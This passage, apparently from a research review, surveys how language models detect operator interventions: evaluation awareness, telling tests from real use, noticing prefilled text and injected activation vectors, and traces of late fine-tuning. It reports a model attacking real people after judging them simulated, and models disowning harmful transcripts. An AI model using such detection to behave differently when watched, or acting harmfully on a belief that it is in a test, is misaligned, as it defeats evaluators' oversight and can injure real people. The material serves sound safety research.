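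In all these examples, the intervention changed which action was best. When an intervention doesn't change the best action, training gives a system no direct reason to tell the regimes apart. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires that some shift change the best policy, and *Discovering Agents* assumes that an agent keeps its decision rule when a change doesn't affect which rule is best.

In version 1 of the plant, noticing the intervention doesn't help a system estimate the pipe temperature, even though the intervention leaves 0.65 nats of evidence per sample. Operators change the real temperature but leave the display accurate, so repeating the displayed value gives zero error whether or not they intervene.

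The same evidence would be useful in a different task. Suppose the system has to predict the radiator temperature from the boiler reading a, having learned from earlier samples which regime it is in. In normal operation the best prediction is a, with a mean squared error of 2. In version 1 the two temperatures are unrelated, so predicting a gives an error of 4, while predicting the radiator's average, 0, gives an error of 3. Noticing the intervention therefore lets the system reduce its mean squared error by 1 in version 1.

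For this reason, a system can represent an intervention even when its current task doesn't require it. It may have learned the distinction for another task, or from earlier training on prediction, where every detectable change affects the loss. Later training on a task that makes no use of the distinction need not erase it. Language models even retain traces of the order in which they saw their training data, although nothing rewarded them for doing so. (An intervention that leaves no evidence is another matter, since no reward can teach a system to detect it.)

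A system that notices an intervention but has no reason to respond will act just like one that missed it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask the system, give it a task in which noticing the intervention helps, or examine its internal activations.

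## Marks in the data that reveal an intervention

A learner can find some marks of an intervention with a simple rule, but it can recognize others only if it knows how its world works or how its operators behave. The table lists seven properties that affect how easily a learner can find an intervention in unlabelled data.

| Property | Detection (when) | Localisation (where) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
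| Operators reuse one replacement value | easier | easier | Genuine readings seldom repeat exactly, and the repeats appear in the altered reading itself |
| Interventions come at regular times | easier | no change | A schedule predicts the next intervention but not its target |
| Replacements have the wrong spread or style | easier | easier | The altered part looks odd even without its neighbours |
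| Operators alter very few episodes, or nearly all | harder | harder | With few, the learner gets little practice and most alarms are false; with nearly all, altered data become the norm |
| Several targets always change together | easier | harder | There is more evidence, but nothing in the data separates the targets |
| The intervention changes which action earns most | easier | easier, if the best action depends on the target | Training then rewards noticing |
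| Operators leave a second source untouched | easier | easier | The learner can compare the altered reading with a genuine one |

Repeated values are the easiest mark to find. Suppose operators fake the pipe gauge in the heating plant by always displaying 0.0. If the gauge shows one decimal place, about 3% of genuine readings are also 0.0, so one such reading is weak evidence, but three in a row would occur by chance about once in 45,000 times. A learner that also compares the display with the boiler and the radiator gets an average of 4.4 nats of evidence from each sample, compared with 2.3 nats for the random replacements in version 3. A gauge with two decimal places would add another 2.3 nats, because a genuine reading would match the operators' value a tenth as often. Ofria's digital organisms could rely on a mark of this kind because his test inputs never changed.

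The share of altered data matters in both directions. In the earlier task of estimating the real pipe temperature, suppose operators fake the display in a share s of episodes. Knowing about each replacement then lowers the mean squared error, relative to the best fixed blend, by

3.5 × s × (1 − s) / (1 + 6s)

The gain from noticing interventions peaks at 0.26 when operators fake about 27% of episodes, then falls to 0.05 at 90%. Training therefore rewards noticing interventions most strongly when they are common but most readings are still genuine.

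Intervention targets that always change together are mainly a problem for a learner that must work out its own variables. It may merge two targets into one, which is why BISCUIT requires each hidden variable to have a distinct interaction pattern. A learner that starts with named variables can report both.

### Traces of training order

The timing of training can also leave a mark inside the system. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a language model's activations reveal when it learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with a random alias, so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. They divided the aliases into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, on one group after another, with five passes through each.

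After fine-tuning, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model about the aliases in a form that had not appeared in fine-tuning, such as "What does [alias] mean?", and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations within each group, which gave six points. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the points lay roughly on a straight line, in exactly the order of training. Four separate runs with different data gave nearly parallel lines. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning.

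Averages can line up even if individual aliases are hard to tell apart, so the researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases from two groups and tested it on the rest. Probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early in the sequence. As a check, the researchers ran probes on a model that had seen all six groups mixed together from the start and on a model without fine-tuning, and they repeated the test with shuffled labels. Accuracy was 50% in all three cases.

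The model could also learn to report this information. In a simpler version with two training stages, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning.

The trace fades slowly under further training. After the six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes on all the data mixed together, where keeping the groups apart had no benefit. Probes still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a second version of the data, with more natural aliases and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. The researchers suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

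It is less clear what the trace records. When the researchers retrained the model on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the trace does not record when the model first saw a group. Fifteen passes moved a group further than five, so the amount of training matters too. Recency alone can't explain why the order survived the mixed training, in which the model saw every group equally recently.

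Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the probes were only detecting that the model is more confident about recent material or has larger activations for it. They balanced the probes' training data on six statistics of the activations and, separately, on seven statistics of the model's outputs. At most positions in the text, balancing lowered accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at random. The main effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where probes reached about 85% accuracy. All of these models are small by current standards, and the data are artificial.

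### What a late correction would leave behind

Operators who want to change what a model believes often fine-tune it on a batch of documents late in training. The experiments suggest that such a batch could leave a detectable trace. But the trace shows only that the batch came late, not that any of it was a correction. Everything else the model learned at that time looks the same, and so does old material that operators repeated.

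The trace is also a weak clue when late corrections are rare. When a probe that is right 90% of the time on both early and late material flags a fact as late, the odds that the fact is late rise by a factor of 9. If one fact in 1,000 came from the late batch, fewer than 1% of the flagged facts would be late. At 63% accuracy, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.7.

Most corrections also concern subjects that the model already knows, and these seem to leave much weaker traces. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every alias in two training stages but asked different kinds of questions in each. The model might learn someone's birth date in the first stage and occupation in the second. Probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and after mixed training they could not identify it at all. A model's activations may therefore reveal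 that a whole subject was new, but little about when one fact about a familiar subject changed.

The researchers had to train probes to detect the trace, and they had to fine-tune the model before it could report its training stages. They write that they "cannot claim that models use this signal during standard inference". They think a model might learn to use it if that lowered its training loss, for instance if documents on the same topic tended to appear close together in training. They also ask whether a model that discovered one inserted belief could then find others inserted at the same time, but their experiments don't answer this.

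### Learning which sources to trust

Even if a model could identify a fact as recent, it could not infer from that alone whether the fact was true. The fact might correct an earlier error, or someone might have invented it for a test. Its source could help if the model had learned which sources are reliable.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied this possibility in language models and in a small experiment on images. Meta-learning means learning something that affects later learning, and it is implicit when nobody trains for it directly. According to *Fresh in Memory*, they found that models' activations encode cues about reliability in some settings.

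Ordinary prediction training would reward a model for learning which headings mark reliable documents. If documents with a certain heading nearly always agree with the rest of the training data, a model that gives them more weight will predict other documents better. If operators attach a heading only to invented documents that contradict the rest of the data, the model should likewise learn to give those documents less weight. The heading would then mark an intervention, with the advantage of appearing on every altered document. But the model could learn this only after seeing the heading used fairly consistently, so a brand-new heading would not yet reveal anything.

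### Would a description of the operators' practices help?

Training text may also contain information about the operators themselves, such as published test methods. A model doesn't necessarily need an explicit statement to learn something of this kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) examined whether language models can infer a fact from indirect evidence scattered across many training documents. It used five tasks, and three of them have close parallels in the problem of recognising interventions:

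- After training on documents with only implicit clues about an unnamed city, a model could state that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions. The parallel is working out an unnamed target.
- After training on the outcomes of single coin flips, models could state whether the coin was biased. The parallel is learning how often operators intervene.
- After training on pairs of inputs and outputs of a function, models could define the function and compute its inverse. If operators always added 2 degrees to a reading, a model that had learned this could subtract 2 and recover the original.

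The models did this without examples in the prompt, and in the city task without writing out any reasoning. But the researchers designed each dataset around one hidden fact, while real documents about testing would be a small and inconsistent part of a model's training data.

A description of the operators' practices is most useful when the data fit two interventions equally well, as with version 1 of the heating plant and a suitably faked boiler display. If a manual states that the operators can edit displays but have no access to the pipes, the learner can conclude that the boiler display is fake. If the manual states only that 19 out of 20 past interventions were on displays, the probability of a faked display is 95%. A description can also name a hidden variable that the learner has labeled only as number 12.

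A model can benefit from the description only if it has learned it, treats it as true, and connects it with the cue when the cue appears. The experiments above address the first two conditions but not the third. Simpler tests, in which researchers put a statement directly into the model's prompt, provide some evidence about how models use descriptions.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

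*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller test that seems to conflict with this. Adding one line to the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the main result comes from a single environment chosen because it was likely to show an effect. The added line also mentions what the benchmark measures, which gives the model part of the objective. Both results are consistent with the idea that a description of an intervention helps a model more if it also explains what the intervention is for.

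### Suspicion that models voice during tests

In many tests of language models, operators invent the whole episode. Another model plays the user and writes the results of every tool the tested model calls. Inferring when operators intervene then means telling whether an episode is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The easiest measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated episodes in which a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. (UK AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.) They counted every mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1%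 with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% without and 36.3% with. The models often mentioned it once and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

The rate can now be much higher. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

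Other tests give rates close to zero. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) screened all its prompts and tool descriptions for wording that could give away the right choice, then searched the models' reasoning for references to a test, benchmark or experiment. It found none in 35,095 pieces of reasoning by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 37 in 44,240 by MiMo-V2.5. The rate depends very much on the unit counted, since the 37 references make up 0.08% of the pieces of reasoning but occurred in 8 of 273 episodes, or 3%.

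Researchers usually have another language model search the transcripts, and that model can be wrong too. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), the search model looked for signs of suspicion, such as the words "scenario" or "simulation". When people checked its findings, every hit for models other than Claude was ambiguous or a false alarm.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats voiced suspicion as a lower bound on recognition, and notes that models without extended reasoning voice it less than 1% of the time. Anthropic has tried to detect unvoiced recognition by examining activations. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored the results. The judge linked an internal sign of test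 awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

### Why the false-positive rate matters

The 96% figure comes entirely from tests. A model that voiced the same suspicion in 96% of its ordinary conversations would get the same score without being able to tell them from tests. To judge how well the suspicion indicates a test, we also need its false-positive rate, which is how often the model voices it in real use.

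The table shows how likely it is that an episode is a test once a model has voiced suspicion, if the model does so in 96% of tests:

| Suspicion voiced in real use | Probability of a test if half of episodes are tests | Probability of a test if 1 in 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 49% |

A model in wide use has far more real conversations than tests, so the last column is more realistic. Even a model that voiced suspicion in only one real episode in 1,000 would be wrong about half the times it did so. A suspicious model can therefore score very well on a set of tests and still be a poor detector.

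### Telling tests and real use apart

Properly measuring whether models recognise tests requires examples of both tests and real use. Souly and colleagues took their examples of real use from logs of their own institute's work with Claude Code, a coding agent. They summarised the task in each log and had a simulator act out the same task with copies of Claude Code's tools and instructions. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test.

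When comparing real and simulated episodes, most models did worse than chance at telling them apart, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When models judged single transcripts without a comparison, they labelled real and simulated episodes as tests at similar rates, so those labels carried little information.

By contrast, models distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use with high accuracy. They often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter as reasons. Souly and colleagues therefore separate two causes of recognition. An unrealistic environment, such as one with a suspiciously convenient tool or an obviously fake result, can reveal that the episode is simulated. An unusual task can raise suspicion even if every detail is realistic, because few people give such tasks to a model.

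The second kind of cue comes from how often the task occurs in real use, not from a flaw in the simulation, so it would also appear in a real emergency. A model that was really given the job of changing its successor's training data would have the same reason to suspect a test, but its suspicion would be wrong.

Broader comparisons also find that models can tell tests from real episodes, though not very reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, 12 models judged material from 13 benchmarks and achieved an AUROC above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. If the suspicion scores for tests and real episodes were normally distributed with the same spread, a judge with an AUROC of 0.75 and a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 9% of tests.

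*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction in activations. In all six open-weight models it examined, linear probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with training order, a successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model acts on it.

### What happens when tests become more realistic

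Changes to a test can affect the two measures very differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to make simulated audits more realistic. Before each step of an audit, the model running the simulation drafts its next message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft for lack of realism, the simulator revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use.

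In one set of experiments, they repeated this 11 times for each step. They measured voiced suspicion with a judge's score, rescaled to 0–100%. To measure recognition, they showed the tested model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which the model ranked the real one higher.

| Tested model | Voiced suspicion, before and after | Real transcript ranked higher, before and after |
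|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% → 2% | 34% → 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% → 2% | 88% → 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% → under 1% | 97% → 89% |

Opus 4.7 almost stopped voicing suspicion, yet it still identified the real transcript in nearly nine pairs out of ten, so the drop in voiced suspicion did not show that the audits had become convincing. Haiku 4.5 ranked the audits as more realistic than real conversations, so it responded to some difference between them but misjudged which were real.

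Ahlqvist and colleagues found almost the reverse effect with another technique, which ran the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, while they controlled what it received. For Sonnet 4.6, the share of pairs in which the audit was judged more realistic rose from 9% to 21%, but voiced suspicion stayed about the same. So a low rate of voiced suspicion is not good evidence that a model can't recognise a test, and a test can become more realistic without changing that rate.

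The side-by-side comparison probably overstates what a model would detect in a live episode, because the model is told that one of the two transcripts is a test and can compare them. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this measure as closer to an upper bound on recognition, and voiced suspicion as a lower bound. The real transcripts in the main comparison were also ordinary conversations, so the subject matter alone could have revealed many of the audits.

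To remove that difference, they started simulations with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with the original. Even with the best single technique, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the simulation more realistic than the original in fewer than 20% of pairs. The earlier models that Souly and colleagues tested were far worse at distinguishing simulated sessions from real ones in a similar comparison. Newer models may be better at this, but the two studies also used different simulators and different real sessions.

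### Right about the test, wrong about its contents

When an episode is partly real, a system needs to know more than that it is a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had reasoned that these people were simulated as part of the evaluation.

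Mythos 5 was right that it was being evaluated but wrong about which parts of its surroundings the operators had invented. When the researchers ran simulated versions of the incident, the model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and it gave invalid justifications. They found similar results in models from other developers.

The same experiments suggest that a suspicion voiced by a model may not always match the answer it would give if asked. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

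## What language models notice about inserted text and altered activations

Mythos 5 misjudged which parts of an episode its operators had supplied. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* has the most direct test so far of whether models can identify such parts. It inserted text into models' own turns and then asked the models about it. Other researchers change a model's activations instead of the text, which lets them choose exactly where the change is.

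### Inserting an opinion the model does not hold

If a model rejects an inserted message in which it plans a crime, it may be refusing the content without recognising that someone else wrote it. The researchers therefore used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions, removed duplicates to leave 1,527, and phrased each one in seven ways. For each tested model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

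The researchers inserted text in three ways:

- **Reasoning:** the start of a chain of thought, cut off mid-sentence for the model to continue
- **Direct answer:** roughly the first 25 words of a reply, also cut off
- **Earlier turn:** a complete reply, after which the user asks for a final answer

Some insertions supported the model's usual choice and others supported the opposite one. The researchers dropped any that did not clearly support the intended choice.

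They then measured resistance, which is the share of replies whose final position goes against the insertion. They also measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own or someone had inserted part of it. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The detection test covers only the "when" question, because the model doesn't have to say which part was inserted.

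### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

When the insertions opposed its preferences, Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of them and never flagged its own text as inserted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions it flagged and the share of its own text it accepted, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Insertion | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
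|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The two measures were almost unrelated across models, with a correlation of 0.08. This makes sense, because a model can resist an insertion without recognizing it. A model that answers the question afresh will often contradict an insertion that differs from its usual answer.

Detection rates also depend heavily on how the researchers asked. Under the strongest prompting they tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning. For text inserted into earlier turns, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason first or when the question explained how prefills work. Detection fell when the question did not mention insertion as a possibility. Warning the model in advance raised both detection and resistance, but it also made the model second-guess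 itself. In the earlier-turn setting, it backed away from its own answer in 12% of untouched trials, up from 1% without the warning.

The 95% figure may partly reflect the method. Claude models do not accept text in their hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible block of reasoning into the reply. Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging inserted reasoning cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, mostly the visible tag that opened the block. For inserted direct answers and earlier turns, its explanations more often cited a voice unlike its own.

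### Style and preference

To separate the effects of style and content, the researchers had four other models rephrase each insertion without changing its argument. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no consistent effect on resistance. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with no change in its detection rate. Arguing for the option that a model disliked mainly affected resistance. Across the eight models, it multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 and the odds of detection by at most 3.7.

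Better imitation made insertions much harder to detect. When the insertions were modelled on five of Opus 4.5's genuine replies, its detection rates for the three kinds of insertion fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%, but it flagged 93% of insertions in pirate dialect. The paper suggests that weaker models scored near chance only because the ordinary insertions were too close to their own style. That explanation fits Gemma 3 27B, which flagged 96% of insertions in exaggerated cute internet speech. It fits DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder less well, because they flagged fewer than 8% of insertions in that style.

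A further test used 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected to the inserted text, it misidentified the cause, blaming a leading question or calling the text its own mistake.

### What gave the transcripts away

The researchers also showed models longer transcripts and asked whether they had written the earlier messages. Accuracy varied widely with the material. With the simplest wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding tasks and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. A model with a general ability to recognise its own writing should do reasonably well on both kinds of material.

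Some models seemed to judge whether they had written code by whether it worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini once claimed to remember the whole thinking process behind a fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the coding work, including most of its own successful solutions.

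Another clue came from the testing software, which attached tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The transcript viewer did not show the tags, but the tested models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. With the tags, Opus 4.5 attributed 34% of chat transcripts to someone else, compared with 10% without them. On coding tasks, the share was slightly lower with the tags.

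In transcripts that showed an AI agent taking harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the earlier messages. The researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 really taking such actions, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own harmful actions.

### Pointing to the inserted sentences

In one experiment, researchers took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models where the inserted text was. None of the models had taken part in the original conversations, so they had to find text that did not fit its surroundings, much as the heating plant's learner looks for a gauge whose reading is inconsistent with those of nearby gauges.

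Each model first received a turn's number and rated how likely it was that someone had replaced or edited that turn. In a separate task, it received the numbered sentences of that turn and listed the ones that someone had inserted or changed.

| Model | Detecting a replaced turn (AUROC) | Listing its foreign sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
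| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The best detectors were among the worst at listing foreign sentences. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that detection and localisation are different abilities, though the conclusion may well be correct. Every sentence in a replaced turn was foreign, so a model could not list a genuine one by mistake, and listing them all would have earned a perfect F1 score of 1. The score therefore mainly measures how many sentences a model listed. A score of 0.12 corresponds to listing about 6% of the sentences, and 0.55 to about 37%. GPT-4o-mini got the highest score although it rated replaced turns as less suspicious than genuine ones.

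One example suggests what went wrong. The researchers inserted a turn about a software tool called LangChain into a conversation about a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability that someone had inserted the turn, explaining that it was completely unrelated to the discussion. But it then listed only one of the turn's four sentences as inserted. It seems to have looked for a sentence that stood out from the rest of the turn, although the whole turn had been inserted.

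The ratings of whole turns are a better guide to localisation. If Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.80 also holds within a single conversation and its ratings are roughly normally distributed, it would give the one replaced turn out of five the highest rating about 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That would be useful localisation, but only to the nearest turn. Testing whether models can find a false sentence would require placing one inside an otherwise genuine reply.

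Models rarely mention tampering unless asked about it. When the researchers asked them only to continue the altered conversations, each model mentioned it in fewer than 1% of replies.

### Concepts injected into activations

Style or formatting can reveal inserted text, but altered activations leave no such clues in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used concept injection, a form of activation steering, to test whether models can still report such alterations. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject thoughts into them, added the vector for a concept such as "dust" to their activations, and asked whether they detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

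Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection layer and strength. None of the standard Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

The model detected injections more reliably than it described them. Lindsey also tried random vectors, which represent no known concept. These had to be about four times as strong before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. In those cases it still named specific words, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up.

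### Checking a word against an earlier intention

Lindsey also combined concept injection with prefills. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to give that answer, Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, before the inserted answer. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often and invented a reason for having thought of bread. The effect occurred only when the injected concept matched the inserted word and was injected before the answer, not during the follow-up question.

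Opus 4.1 seems to detect an inserted word partly by comparing it with a trace of what it had been about to output. Operators who insert a word usually leave this trace unchanged, so it provides a second source of evidence. When Lindsey altered the trace to match the inserted word, much of the evidence of an intervention disappeared. This effect was strongest when the alteration was made slightly past the middle of the network, while the model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. Detecting inserted words and detecting injected thoughts therefore probably use different mechanisms.

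### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may carry evidence of an intervention and still deny it. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), researchers injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's answers gave almost no sign that it had noticed.

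The researchers then converted the activations at each layer into word predictions. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. More of this signal reached the answer when the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states. With that document, the probability of answering "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% when there was none. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

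*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers an explanation for the default denials, based on experiments that injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* as a two-stage process. Some features early in the network carry evidence of an injection and suppress later "gate" features that otherwise produce the answer "no". If the evidence is too weak to suppress the gates, the model denies the injection. Zou and colleagues caution that the analysis relied on a separately trained approximation of the model, which may not match its real computation.

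*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) also finds that this circuit emerges from preference optimisation, which trains a model towards preferred answers. This fits Lindsey's finding that models without any such later training raised many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injections.

Ferrara's own experiments give an extreme case of models failing to report a signal present in their activations. Ferrara injected a vector that represents pain into open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials with an active vector. Yet linear probes, applied at the point where the models began their reports, distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After a small amount of extra training, the models could report the injected state almost perfectly on tasks they had not seen. A model's denial is therefore weak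 evidence that it has no information about an intervention.

### Training models to detect steering

Models can learn to report injections much more reliably than they do by default. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. After fine-tuning, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, with no false alarms. It named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43% of injections.

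The researchers explain why this should be learnable with a simple model. Suppose ordinary activations follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and operators add a vector v with strength α. The KL divergence between altered and ordinary activations is then

D = ½ α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Doubling the strength of a change to a model's activations quadruples the evidence for it. Consistent with this, detection in one model rose from near zero below a strength of 1 to over 90% at 2. The direction of the change matters too, because changes are easier to detect in directions where activations ordinarily vary little.

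However, the models had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested vectors built by other methods and measured their cosine similarity to the vectors used in training, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The tested model detected 64% to 96% of vectors with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, and fewer than 10% of those below 0.3. It could miss an equally large change in a different direction, as a CUSUM detector can when it is designed for a different intervention.

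Here too, better detection did not bring better resistance. The trained models gave the wrong answers that researchers steered them towards more often than the untrained ones did. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 83% to 13%.

### Finding the altered position

Two groups have tested whether models can tell where researchers altered their activations. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first used yes-or-no questions to test whether Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model than Lindsey's, could detect injections at all. Its apparent 97% accuracy at detecting strong injections into the first layer was only a general bias towards saying yes. The same injections pushed it just as far towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

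The researchers then showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. With the best settings, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain this, because such a bias doesn't favour one sentence number over another. The model succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8.

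So a model that showed no real detection could still localise an injection. In the heating plant, detection was the easier task. Localisation was easier here because the model already knew that one of the sentences was altered. It only had to compare them, without deciding whether the evidence was strong enough to report an injection.

Zou and colleagues tested both tasks together. They gave the model a prompt with ten labelled words and, without changing the text, injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none".

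| Model | Named the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages combine very different results for different kinds of label. Gemma found 84% of the altered positions when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order, but only 39% when they were number words in random order. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 87% of trials where nothing was altered. The figures are also somewhat favourable, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept only the 300 concepts that each model had localised most accurately in earlier trials.

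Two checks narrow down what the models responded to. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the models were not reacting to just any disturbance. Accuracy was also low when the researchers put the concept words into the text and left the activations alone.

Whether a model reported a change and which position it named depended on different parts of the network. The researchers examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers mainly affected whether the model reported any change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. The researchers then combined the middle heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model usually named the position that matched the later heads. When the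 researchers reset the middle heads to their ordinary values, the model tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the location.

### Changed text or changed activations

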